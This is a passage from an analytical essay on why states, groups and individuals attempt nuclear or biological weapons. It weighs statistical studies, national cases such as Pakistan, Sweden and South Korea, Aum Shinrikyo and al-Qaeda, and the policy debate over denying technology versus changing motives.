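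An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb, for reasons unrelated to their capacity, and that all 20 try to build one. Fifteen of them first build large nuclear laboratories. Of the other 80 states, 20 build such laboratories for civil purposes. Among the 35 states with laboratories, 43 per cent try to build a bomb, compared with 8 per cent of the 65 without. A researcher would find that states with laboratories are more than five times as likely to try, although the laboratories have no effect on the decision.

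Kroenig tries to deal with part of the problem by matching country-years with sensitive assistance to country-years without it that are similar in income, industry, rivalry, alliances, government and trade. After matching, assistance multiplies the risk of acquiring weapons by about 13, more than before. But matching only works for what researchers can measure, and nobody has a good measure of how much a government secretly wants the bomb.

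In the unmatched data, states that had received assistance were in a lasting rivalry in 76 per cent of the country-years, compared with 27 per cent for other states. Kroenig found in another study that states are more likely to give sensitive assistance to a state that shares an enemy with them. The Soviet Union, for example, helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be able to deter one. A dangerous enemy can therefore make a state want the bomb and also make another state willing to help it, so statistical estimates of the effect of assistance may include some of the effect of having the enemy.

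Nuclear programmes can also affect incentives. A state that starts one alarms its neighbours, and some of the hostility it later faces is a response to the programme, so a simple comparison can overstate how much threats lead states to start programmes. For protection, the bias runs the other way. The United States gave security guarantees to some of the states that most needed them, so its allies include several that might otherwise have been very likely to start programmes. Simply comparing allies with other states would make the guarantees look less effective than they are.

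### Does NPT membership make a difference?

Jo and Gartzke found that members of the NPT are less likely to have weapons programmes. Kroenig found that they are less likely to acquire weapons, in every model that included membership. It is much harder to say whether the treaty causes these differences.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that governments choose whether to join the treaty. Some countries had no interest in nuclear weapons and gladly joined. The ideal test would assign membership at random and compare members with non-members, but that is impossible.

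Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all 80 join the treaty. Of the 20 interested states, 10 join and 10 stay out, and 5 states in each group start a programme. Then 5 of the 90 members (6 per cent) start a programme, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members (50 per cent). Membership seems to cut the risk by almost nine-tenths, although the treaty has not changed any state's decision.

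A state may also join the treaty under outside pressure. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, during its weapons programme, while the United States was pressing the government to stop. Any restraint that seems to come from the treaty in this case is therefore partly due to American pressure.

Looking at changes among the treaty's members is more informative. Kaplow used data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations of the regime in recent years. He argues that each member is willing to comply only as long as the others do, and that it judges this from the others' record. Self-selection cannot easily explain this result, because the membership stays mostly the same while the number of violations rises and falls. Growing international tension could still cause both the earlier violations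 and the later ones. If Kaplow is right, preventing one attempt also prevents some later ones.

### Bell's test of the statistics

By the mid-2010s researchers had proposed far more explanations for proliferation than there were cases of it. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) took 31 variables that earlier studies had considered significant and tested them in three ways.

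- **Extreme bounds analysis** checks whether a variable's effect depends on what else is in the model. The researcher runs the model again and again with different sets of other variables. With 31 variables, there are 4,060 ways to choose three companions for any one of them. A robust variable has much the same effect in nearly all of these models, while a fragile one is significant only in the company of certain others.
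- **Cross-validation** checks whether a model can predict cases it has not used. The researcher sets some of the data aside, fits the model to the rest, and sees how well it predicts the part set aside. A model that has merely adapted to the oddities of a few countries will do badly.
- **Random forests** are large collections of decision trees, each of which splits the data by one variable after another, for example first by rivalry and then by industry. They can find combinations that a standard model misses, such as a threat that matters only to industrial states.

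Only a minority of the variables explained past proliferation well, and even fewer helped to predict it. Bell concludes that this literature's findings are more tentative than scholars usually realise.

Nuclear acquisition is hard to predict because it is so rare. Kroenig's main analysis covers 5,901 country-years, and only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period. Someone who predicted "no acquisition" for every country-year would be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time without knowing anything about proliferation. A useful model has to identify the few exceptions, and researchers have only a handful of cases from which to build one.

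Solingen and Malnight (2023) agree with most of this in their reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*. They stress that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect, and they think bad measurement is a large part of the problem. Bell suggests that threats may predict poorly because they affect decisions only through leaders' perceptions. Solingen and Malnight reply that Solingen's earlier work had already argued and tested this by treating domestic politics as the filter through which governments judge their security.

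Their other example is trade. Several studies, including Kroenig's, have found that states with more foreign trade are no less likely to seek or get the bomb, which seems to count against Solingen's theory of outward-looking governments. Solingen and Malnight reply that the theory is about a government's strategy, not its current trade volume. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, adopted an outward-looking strategy in 1964, when his country still traded very little. Their objection to the measure is fair, but Park is an awkward example for the theory because he began a nuclear weapons programme a few years later.

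They also object that most models add up the effects of separate variables and miss how those variables combine. The decision rule supports this objection, because under that rule resources can change the decision only for states that value the bomb more than they fear the penalty. In Kroenig's main model, industry instead multiplies the risk by the same factor for every state, whether or not that state has a reason to want a bomb. Random forests can handle such combinations, but Bell used them and still found no variable that consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

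Solingen and Malnight prefer careful comparison of cases, and say such work has shown a strong link since the 1970s between giving up nuclear weapons and embracing the world economy. Bell's 31 variables do not include the political strength of the coalitions that favour embracing the world economy. This would be hard to add because a researcher has to judge which coalition is in charge, and knowing the outcome may bias that judgement.

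Other studies look for predictors that the standard variables leave out. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) examines whether a leader's past as a rebel affects proliferation. Such an effect could help explain why a country's policy changes when its enemies and its economy have not. *Predicting Proliferation* focuses on "triggers", the conditions under which a state with latent capacity is most likely to begin a full weapons effort. It therefore compares only states that could make a serious start, as a test of the second claim should.

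### Changes over time

Most statistical studies assume that the causes of proliferation were the same in 1945 as in 2010. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow gives three reasons to doubt this: nuclear technology has become easier to get, the strategic environment has changed, and there is now a nonproliferation regime.

He uses a variant of cross-validation to test the assumption that the causes of proliferation stayed the same over time. He fits a model to the data from one period, uses it to predict proliferation in other periods, then moves the window forward and repeats. If the causes were constant, a model built on one period should predict the others about equally well. He concludes that the dynamics underlying proliferation have shifted.

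This limits how far we can apply Jo and Gartzke's figures, which end in 1992. Their estimate of the effect of technical capacity averages over years when enrichment needed enormous plants and years when, according to Kemp, a small team could build centrifuges. If most states have since gained enough capacity to start a programme, the effect of capacity on who tries could now be much smaller than 14 percentage points. That would support the second claim today, even if it was wrong for the 1950s. Kaplow's result makes such a change more plausible, but the causes of proliferation could have changed without shifting from resources to incentives.

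A shift would also help to explain Bell's results. Suppose technical capacity mattered greatly before 1970 and hardly at all afterwards. A model covering both periods would estimate a single moderate effect, which would be wrong for each. It would then predict badly whenever the test data came mostly from one period. Splitting the data by period avoids this but leaves even fewer attempts in each part.

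### Two poor states that tried and three rich ones that did not

Case studies can show a government's situation when it made its decision, which yearly averages hide. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) compares states on three things in the period before each one got the bomb or gave up trying: how threatened it was, how strong it was relative to its enemies, and how well its allies protected it. The table below makes a simpler version of this comparison for seven states, with income in place of military strength.

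| State | Time of decision | Income | Main threat | Protection | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1972 | Very low | India | Weak | Built the bomb |
| North Korea | Around 1980 | Low | United States, South Korea | Two nuclear allies, little trusted | Built the bomb |
| Japan | Late 1960s | High | China, Soviet Union | Strong | Studied the option and declined |
| Sweden | 1950s and 1960s | Very high | Soviet Union | None by treaty | Did weapons research, then stopped |
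| Italy | Late 1950s to 1970s | Fairly high | Soviet Union | Strong | Discussed a joint project, then joined the NPT |
| South Korea | Early 1970s | Low but rising | North Korea | Strong but weakening | Started, then stopped |
| Taiwan | 1960s and 1970s | Low but rising | China | Weakening | Started, then stopped |

Pakistan's leaders decided to seek the bomb in January 1972, a few weeks after India had defeated them in a war in which the country lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. Pakistan belonged to two American-backed alliances and had good relations with China, but neither the United States nor China had prevented the defeat. Its income per head was less than a tenth of Japan's. French and Chinese help made the programme easier, but it came afterwards, so it cannot have prompted that decision.

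North Korea is also poor, but its alliances complicate the case. It signed defence treaties with the Soviet Union and China in 1961, so a variable that records only whether a state has a nuclear-armed ally would classify it as well protected. But its leaders had reasons to doubt both allies, and the Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990. The United States also kept nuclear weapons in South Korea until 1991. Pakistani help with enrichment came in the late 1990s, about two decades after the programme began.

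Japan had the money and the engineers, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave it a reason to worry. Secret studies for the Japanese government in the late 1960s recommended against nuclear weapons, partly because of the diplomatic damage they would do. Japan also had a defence treaty with the United States. It signed the NPT in 1970 and received French help with reprocessing from 1971, which increased its ability to build nuclear weapons.

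Italy had similar protection through NATO, and American nuclear weapons on its soil. In 1957 and 1958 it discussed joint nuclear weapons work with France and West Germany, until de Gaulle ended the talks. It ratified the NPT only in 1975. Italian leaders were evidently interested in a share in nuclear weapons, but they made no sustained effort of their own as long as NATO gave them that share.

We cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of protection using these four states alone, because the two rich ones were also the two with a reliable ally. Sweden was rich but belonged to no alliance. It lay close to the Soviet Union and had a strong nuclear industry, and its defence scientists spent years on weapons research. But the government put off deciding whether to build weapons, and signed the NPT in 1968.

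Sweden did not build a bomb, although a simple security theory would have predicted one. Defenders of the theory can reply that Swedish leaders privately expected American help in a war, and that the armed forces came to prefer spending the money on conventional weapons. There is some historical evidence for both points. The ruling Social Democrats were also deeply divided about the bomb, which fits an explanation based on domestic politics. All of these explanations concern Sweden's incentives rather than a shortage of means.

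The Swedish case also shows how much the statistics depend on definitions. Sweden did years of organised weapons research, which could count as an attempt, but its government never decided to build a weapon. The list of projects that Hymans used omits Sweden, while a broader list could include it as a programme that ended. The data contain so few attempts that reclassifying one or two states can change a result.

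### Two allies that tried and stopped

South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because their American protection changed within a few years. The United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea in 1971. It also began to improve relations with China, Taiwan's main enemy, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Both governments had long depended on American protection and now had reason to doubt it. South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, started a nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan had begun weapons-related work after China's 1964 nuclear test and continued it in the 1970s.

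Neither country suddenly became richer or more skilled then, though both economies were growing fast. The American withdrawal best explains the timing of South Korea's decision, because the country faced the same enemy as before, already wanted to be safe, and gained means only gradually. Comparing South Korea before and after the withdrawal is closer to an experiment than comparing Pakistan with Sweden, which differ in almost everything.

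The United States found out about the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes and told both governments to stop. South Korea had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but dropped the purchase in early 1976 after Washington warned that continuing the work would put at risk their security relationship and American help with civil nuclear power. The United States also made Taiwan end its reprocessing work in the late 1970s.

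Taiwan and South Korea were both willing, and able enough, to make a serious start on nuclear weapons. Kroenig includes them among the states that wanted the weapons but did not get enough foreign help, with Taiwan receiving little and South Korea none. That is true, but it leaves out that South Korea had found a supplier and lost it because its ally objected. The ally cut off equipment, which reduced the chance of success, and threatened to withdraw protection, which raised the penalty for trying.

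American pressure did not remove the wish for a bomb. Taiwan later resumed secret work, and the United States forced it to shut down a research reactor in 1988 after a senior nuclear scientist defected. *The Right Tool* (2021) argues from data for 1945 to 2012 that lasting peacetime commitments are the most effective way to get states to abandon nuclear programmes, and that coercion sometimes works but often makes proliferation more likely. South Korea and Taiwan are hard to classify as cases of either commitment or coercion, because the United States threatened to withdraw protection it was already providing. That protection made the threats credible, and the United States had no similar leverage over North Korea.

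These cases can refute sweeping claims. Pakistan disproves the claim that poor states cannot make a serious attempt, and Japan and Sweden disprove the claim that any state able to build the bomb eventually will. But the cases cannot show how much each cause matters on average. Even if we class income, threat and protection only as high or low, there are eight possible combinations, so seven states leave at least one without an example. The seven are also well known because they illustrate particular points, so they are not a representative sample.

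Adding Brazil to the cases upsets the pattern. Debs and Monteiro start their book with a quotation from Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said that building an atomic bomb there would be stupid because the country had no threats. His reasoning fits the security model. Yet Hymans's list includes a Brazilian weapons project that began in the 1970s, and Germany was helping Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing by 1979. The lack of threats may explain why Brazil gave up without getting a bomb, but it doesn't explain why the project began.

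## Small groups and individuals who want mass destruction

Brazil had no serious enemy, but it could begin a nuclear weapons project partly because it already had engineers, laboratories and a government budget. Hardly any private group has all three. Private resources range from one person's savings to a large sect's millions of dollars, and very few people at any level want mass destruction. Bostrom writes that, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever possessed nuclear weapons.

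Small groups and individuals have made too few attempts for researchers to use the statistical methods they apply to states. Much of what outsiders know about how such groups work comes from one Japanese cult.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The group had also spent years trying to kill people with biological weapons, apparently without harming anyone.

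Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The leaders were recalling events up to twenty years old, so some details are uncertain. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings and adds his own assessment in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

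The cult Aum Shinrikyō began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive it. Finally, he taught that they should hasten it. By then, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum held that mass destruction was needed to purify the world and punish wrongdoers.

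Aum's violence escalated gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention from the authorities. The next year the cult killed the dead man's best friend, who had tried to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks these crimes made later ones easier and trapped the people who had taken part, who could go to prison if they left. He traces Aum's shift toward mass killing to the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

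By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes and bought a Russian military helicopter. It also bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for a bomb. Some of its other projects were fantasies, such as a machine to cause earthquakes.

The man in charge of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, but he had little practical experience with bacteria, which the cult was trying to use. Another senior member was a doctor. Danzig said at the CNAS launch event that a properly trained chemist can follow a written procedure, while growing bacteria takes skill that comes only from practice. He mainly uses this difference to explain why the chemical programme killed people and the biological one did not. Bleek thinks Aum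 most likely never had a harmful organism, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had.

The cult's organisation helped it start but made its work worse. Senior leaders ran the programmes themselves, even driving the trucks, and kept trying after repeated failures. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, much as Saddam's scientists hid their delays from him. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's failures to fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological limits and a capricious leader.

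Steven Bucci, a former American defence official, is more alarmed. In Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011), he argues that Aum had several chances to do far more damage and missed them only because of luck and its own strange internal dynamics. Bleek partly agrees, since he blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. But the beliefs that made Aum incompetent also gave it a reason to try, so a group with the same money and better judgement would be less likely to want an apocalypse, though more dangerous if it did.

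Aum supports a version of the second claim. Many companies, universities and churches had more money and better scientists but did not try to kill thousands of people, so resources can't explain why Aum tried, although a lack of skill probably explains why its biological attacks failed. However, the claim is about incentives that come from an actor's situation, and Aum's main motive was a doctrine. Its election defeat was part of its situation, but other parties lose elections without building weapons. Bleek attributes the revival of Aum's biological programme in 1992 to Asahara's whims rather than to any outside event.

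### Al-Qaeda

Unlike Aum, Al-Qaeda had the protection of a government, the Taliban, which sheltered it in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, by Rosenau, Parachini and Daly (2005) of the research institute RAND, notes that Osama bin Laden had contact with Pakistani nuclear scientists.

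Nothing suggests that this contact produced a weapon. The RAND study concludes that even a large budget and a state's protection do not guarantee success, and that swindlers have cheated sophisticated terrorists who were looking for nuclear material. It also finds that Russian officials were less corrupt, and Russian nuclear materials more secure, than many Western analysts had claimed. The shortage of fissile material slows states, and it is a much greater obstacle for a group that has to steal the material or buy it from criminals.

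Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had considered biological weapons because the enemy kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara heard similar warnings, but after his followers' repeated failures he decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Public alarm can therefore raise a group's estimate of its chance of success, p in the decision rule, and failed attempts can lower it again.

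On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, about 150 times as many as Aum killed with sarin. A group that can do this has less reason to spend years on an unfamiliar weapon that may not work. A group may therefore be willing to kill on a huge scale without being willing to attempt a biological or nuclear programme.

### Why attempts are rare

Experts have often expected worse attacks than have occurred. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. In 2008, an American commission predicted such an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one, according to Adalja's *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015).

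Hymans observed in 2016 that the predictions of biological catastrophe made since 2001 had not come true. This is evidence that the forecasters overestimated the danger, but it is limited. If attacks came at a steady rate, with a 50% chance of at least one in any five years, there would still be a one in eight chance of fifteen years without any. If the rate were one attack in fifty years, fifteen years without any would be likely.

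#### Aims that mass killing would defeat

Most violent groups want something that mass killing would prevent them from getting, such as territory, recognition or popular support. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Brian Jenkins (1976) argued that mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and could turn the population against them. He thought hoaxes and minor nuclear incidents were more likely than a bomb. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) found no evidence that such groups had tried to acquire nuclear material. He added that new kinds of adversary more willing to go nuclear might appear, as Aum and al-Qaeda later did.

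Jenkins and Lauder (2016) disagree in *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years* about whether many more groups and individuals who want mass destruction will appear. Lauder, who used to run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, thinks the threat of nuclear terrorism is growing and that governments should prepare for it now.

#### Skills that are hard to pass on

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people cannot fully write down and that others learn by working alongside them. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article and later a book, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons depend on tacit knowledge much more than most threat assessments assume. The book compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's. Even the two superpowers had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site or team to another, and Aum lost skills when it moved its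 operations out of Tokyo for security.

Secrecy makes it harder for people to learn from colleagues, because they cannot talk freely. A terrorist group has to work in secret and usually has no older laboratory to learn from. A state's published research will not make up for this if a short article leaves out what a team learned over a decade.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, largely accept this argument but raise several objections. Hymans complains that the book never defines success. An army needs a predictable weapon that spares its own troops, but a group that only wants to kill many people does not, so evidence that armies struggled is weaker evidence that terrorists would. He points out that in 1979, years before the Soviet Union had the battlefield weapon it wanted, an accidental anthrax leak from a Soviet plant might have killed tens of thousands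 if the wind had blown towards the town.

Eden asks whether the argument will still hold with new methods, such as the precise gene editing introduced in 2012. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are mostly from the twentieth century, so they can't show whether it will. The same question now applies to AI systems that coach novices.

#### Police and intelligence work

Japanese police pursued Aum with so little effort that its members committed serious crimes for six years. Yet even occasional police action disrupted the weapons programmes. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

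Bostrom claims that no punishment could deter the apocalyptic residual. Aum's leaders were willing to bring on the end of the world, but they feared arrest because a raid would have ended the project. They also expected to survive the apocalypse. Such a group may respond to the risk of being stopped even if the threat of later punishment doesn't deter it.

#### Willing people who are seldom capable

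Hymans argues that the states and terrorist groups that most want weapons of mass destruction are the least likely to succeed, because they routinely violate the norms of good scientific work. He calls the idea of a lone terrorist making such a weapon in a basement a Hollywood fantasy. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases offer some support. The Iraqi programme, for example, started with a reasonable scientific base, but the regime replaced many of its professionals with party loyalists.

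If one person in a thousand were willing to cause mass destruction, one in a thousand were able to, and the two traits were unrelated, one person in a million would be both. If the traits that make people willing also make them bad at the work, fewer people would be both. Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with scientific training, which shows that willingness and ability can overlap, but those recruits accomplished little for the group.

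#### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations predict few successful attacks, so counting attacks cannot separate them. They differ in what should happen earlier.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the known cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing would defeat most groups' aims | Few attempts, even where the means are easy to get | Very few known attempts; Aum and al-Qaeda are exceptions |
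| Skills are hard to pass on | Well-funded attempts fail even when nobody interferes | Aum's biological programme failed despite money and slack policing |
| Policing works | Many foiled plots, and more successes where police are slack | Police action interrupted Aum for long periods but did not end its efforts before 1995 |
| Willing people are seldom capable | Failures come from bad judgement more than from the task itself | Aum bungled badly, but the task was also hard |

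The small number of attempts is the most informative fact. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make biological agents and spread them through the air, or to use anthrax: Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters to American media and politicians. If difficulty were the only obstacle, there should be many failed attempts, unless groups know how hard the work is and don't try. Al-Zawahiri's remark suggests that at least one group had heard it was easy.

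Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, gives a useful test case, although he uses it to make a different point. Islamic State briefly held the Mosul Dam in Iraq in 2014, and Egert imagines that destroying it could have drowned half a million people. The group needed no rare skill to do this and the police could not have stopped it, but it left the dam standing. A flood would have swept through Mosul, which Islamic State ruled and wanted to keep. The case fits the first explanation well, even though Islamic State was one of the most brutal groups of its time.

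The evidence suggests that so few groups try because few want mass destruction, and that a lack of skill was an important reason why Aum's biological programme failed. The effect of policing is the hardest to judge, because intelligence services keep many foiled plots secret and a person who gives up an idea for fear of arrest leaves no record. To estimate this effect, researchers would need files on abandoned and foiled plots from several countries, including some with weak police.

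### How many people would do it

Bostrom guesses that the apocalyptic residual exceeds one person in a million. He bases this on the argument that people differ so much in character and circumstance that some small fraction would choose almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating. They might act from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. This argument makes it likely that the fraction is above zero, but it doesn't support one in a million over one in ten million.

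The effect of an error depends on who has access to the weapon. The table below applies three possible shares to the world's eight billion people and to the roughly 180,000 experienced users of genetic techniques Sotos counted. It assumes that those scientists are just as willing as anyone else.

| Share who would act | People in the world | Expected number among 180,000 scientists | Chance of at least one scientist |
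|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1.8 | 83% |

A tenfold error in estimating how many people want mass destruction would hardly matter if anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home, because 800 people who each destroyed a city would be enough to devastate civilisation. But if only the scientists could make the weapon, the same error could be the difference between it being very unlikely and very likely that one of them would use it.

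Sotos and Bostrom both use the figure "one in a million", but it implies very different levels of danger because they apply it to different things. For Sotos it is a chance *per year*, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.18 every year. For Bostrom it is the share of people who have the motive. On his reading there is only a 16 per cent chance that at least one of today's scientists has it, and the risk grows over time only as people change or new ones enter the field.

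Aum provides a rough check on Bostrom's figure. About a dozen members of its inner circle personally carried out its crimes and attacks, which is one in about 800 of its Japanese members and one in ten million people in Japan. The share of the population is a tenth of Bostrom's figure, but it isn't a good estimate of the residual. The true share could be higher, because other Japanese people may have had similar wishes but no means of acting on them. The dozen were also not independent, since Asahara drew them all in and the number might have been zero without him.

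#### Why asking people does not help

Surveys cannot measure how many people want mass destruction, because such people are too rare. If one person in a million would really destroy a city, and one in a thousand would say so as a joke or by mistake, a survey of a million people would find about a thousand who said yes. At most one of them would mean it, since the person who would really do it might answer no.

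Written threats are similarly weak evidence of what someone will do. Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. Many other people write about mass destruction and do nothing. Intentions also change. In 1985, when Asahara ran a yoga studio, he said he wanted to prevent the apocalypse.

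Attempts are a better guide to who will act under present conditions, but they may understate how many people would act if the means became easy to obtain. Someone willing to press a button might never spend five years learning microbiology. To estimate how many people would use an easy weapon, researchers would need to know how much effort willing people are prepared to make, and the few known cases provide very little evidence of this.

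### Motives as well as access

When few people would misuse a technology, a blanket restriction mostly inconveniences harmless people. Danzig compares dealing with cults to Russian roulette because most are harmless, a few are dangerous, and nobody can yet reliably tell which.

Ćirković thinks this is partly because so few people have tried. He complains that the debate about Bostrom's hypothesis pays little attention to who belongs to the residual, and he wants researchers to ask which traits and experiences put someone there. His own answer, that totalitarianism radicalises many of them, fits the known cases only loosely. Aum developed in a democracy and attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. Even in the novel he relies on, the scientist's main ally is a billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism.

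His more useful point is that many destructive projects probably need several people who can work together, so persuading some of them to stop could end a project even if others remained willing. He also hopes that people radicalised by opposing a tyranny still have a moral sense that would make them easier to win back, though he admits this needs more research.

Aum's history suggests where such efforts might have worked. A member who wanted to leave in 1989 had good reason to fear for his life, and those who had helped with a crime also had reason to fear the police. Protecting people who left and reducing sentences for those who gave evidence would have made leaving easier. Bleek recommends responding firmly to a group's first, smaller crimes. An early arrest can stop the escalation and keep other members from becoming so involved that they feel unable to leave.

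Controls on access can be narrow too. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Honest researchers would lose some convenience, but a group like Aum would have to order from a supplier that might report it. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, apparently because it feared investigators could trace the purchase.

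## Denial or persuasion: the debate over nuclear nonproliferation policy

A small group that cannot buy what it needs will often get stuck, but a state may learn to make it. The United States has tried since the 1950s to keep the gas centrifuge from other countries. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how American officials sought an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret. The understanding has been in effect since 1960, but it did not stop A. Q. Khan from stealing Dutch designs or the technology from reaching Iran and North Korea.

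How far governments should rely on denying technology depends partly on whether resources or incentives determine who attempts dangerous projects. If resources do, governments should restrict technology, but if incentives do, they should change the threats, guarantees, penalties and prestige that other governments weigh. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that this question has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

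### Kemp's case for working on motives

Kemp argues that institutions focused on technology will be inadequate if states can build centrifuges secretly and without foreign help. He thinks policy may have to return to institutions focused on motives. He told MIT News that where states want the bomb because of a threat, other governments will have to reduce that threat. Where states want prestige, he suggests building a norm that leads people to vilify rather than worship a leader who seeks nuclear weapons.

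His model for such a norm is chemical weapons. He says that only a few dictators built them, and that those states became outcasts and their regimes collapsed. This oversimplifies the history, since the United States and the Soviet Union built the largest chemical arsenals of the Cold War without becoming outcasts. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, notes that Syria faced only token military punishment for using chemical weapons repeatedly. The chemical weapons treaty also applies its ban to every member, while the NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons.

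Kemp accepts that a nuclear norm would require the United States to seriously consider how useful its own arsenal is. But smaller arsenals alone may do little to prevent proliferation. Miller cites a statistical study that found no significant link between the size of the American arsenal and the likelihood that other countries pursue nuclear weapons.

A harder problem for Kemp is that the states that most need persuading are also the hardest to persuade. He says the difficult cases are isolated states such as North Korea, states such as Iran that believe they have made enemies of the superpowers, and states whose existence is at stake. These states have the most to gain from a bomb, and several of them have little trade and few friendly relations left to lose.

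### What a delay is worth

Kemp would keep export controls as a hurdle, so he and the defenders of denial disagree about emphasis. Jenkins compares him to Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and other Manhattan Project scientists, who warned that controls could only delay states. Defenders of denial can accept this and still value the delay highly, because a longer programme gives other governments more time to find it, punish the state for it or attack it. The state's own government may also fall or change its mind in the meantime.

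In Hymans's list, successful projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. Suppose a project will succeed unless something stops it, and the chance of being stopped is the same every year. The table applies these assumptions to the poor, threatened state from the decision rule, which values a bomb at 100, spends 20 on the attempt and expects a penalty of 10.

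| Chance each year that something stops the project | Chance of finishing in 7 years | Expected gain | Chance of finishing in 17 years | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | +57 | 71% | +41 |
| 5% | 70% | +40 | 42% | +12 |
| 10% | 48% | +18 | 17% | −13 |

If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the state starts a seven-year project but not a 17-year one. Export controls that added those ten years would have prevented the attempt itself, without changing how much the state wanted a bomb. The effect is probably larger than the table shows, because a longer project also costs more and gives others more chances to impose the penalty.

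At 2 per cent, the same delay makes little difference. Delay is valuable only if other governments can find the programme and are willing to act. Kemp's finding that small centrifuge plants are very hard to detect therefore matters as much to this dispute as his finding that they are easy to build.

Governments can also change motives by supplying technology. The United States has long offered help with civil nuclear power in return for safeguards and promises not to build weapons. Miller credits this offer with helping to persuade South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden to give up weapons programmes or not to start them. A supplier that refused all nuclear trade would lose this influence.

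### New suppliers and competition between them

Denial works only if the states that can sell nuclear technology agree not to. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, warned that developing countries were starting to trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves. Their main example is a barter between Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan wanted missiles but was short of hard currency. North Korea had missiles and wanted to enrich uranium because it had frozen its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States. According to unnamed officials, North Korea supplied missile plans from as early as 1993, and Khan's laboratory began sending centrifuge blueprints and parts in about 1998.

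Braun and Chyba feared that if such rings grew, the established suppliers' export controls would become irrelevant. New programmes would also be cheaper and faster, leaving other governments less time to react. They wanted to strengthen controls and secure fissile material in the former Soviet Union, but thought that reducing demand would become more important. They thought NPT members should receive greater benefits and reassurance about their neighbours, and face greater consequences for leaving.

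The rings have not had the effect the paper warned of. North Korea is the only state to have acquired nuclear weapons since the paper was published, and Libya bought a centrifuge plant from Khan's network but never got it working. Still, the barter shows a weakness of denial. The 1994 agreement closed North Korea's plutonium route while its leaders still wanted a bomb, so they looked for another route.

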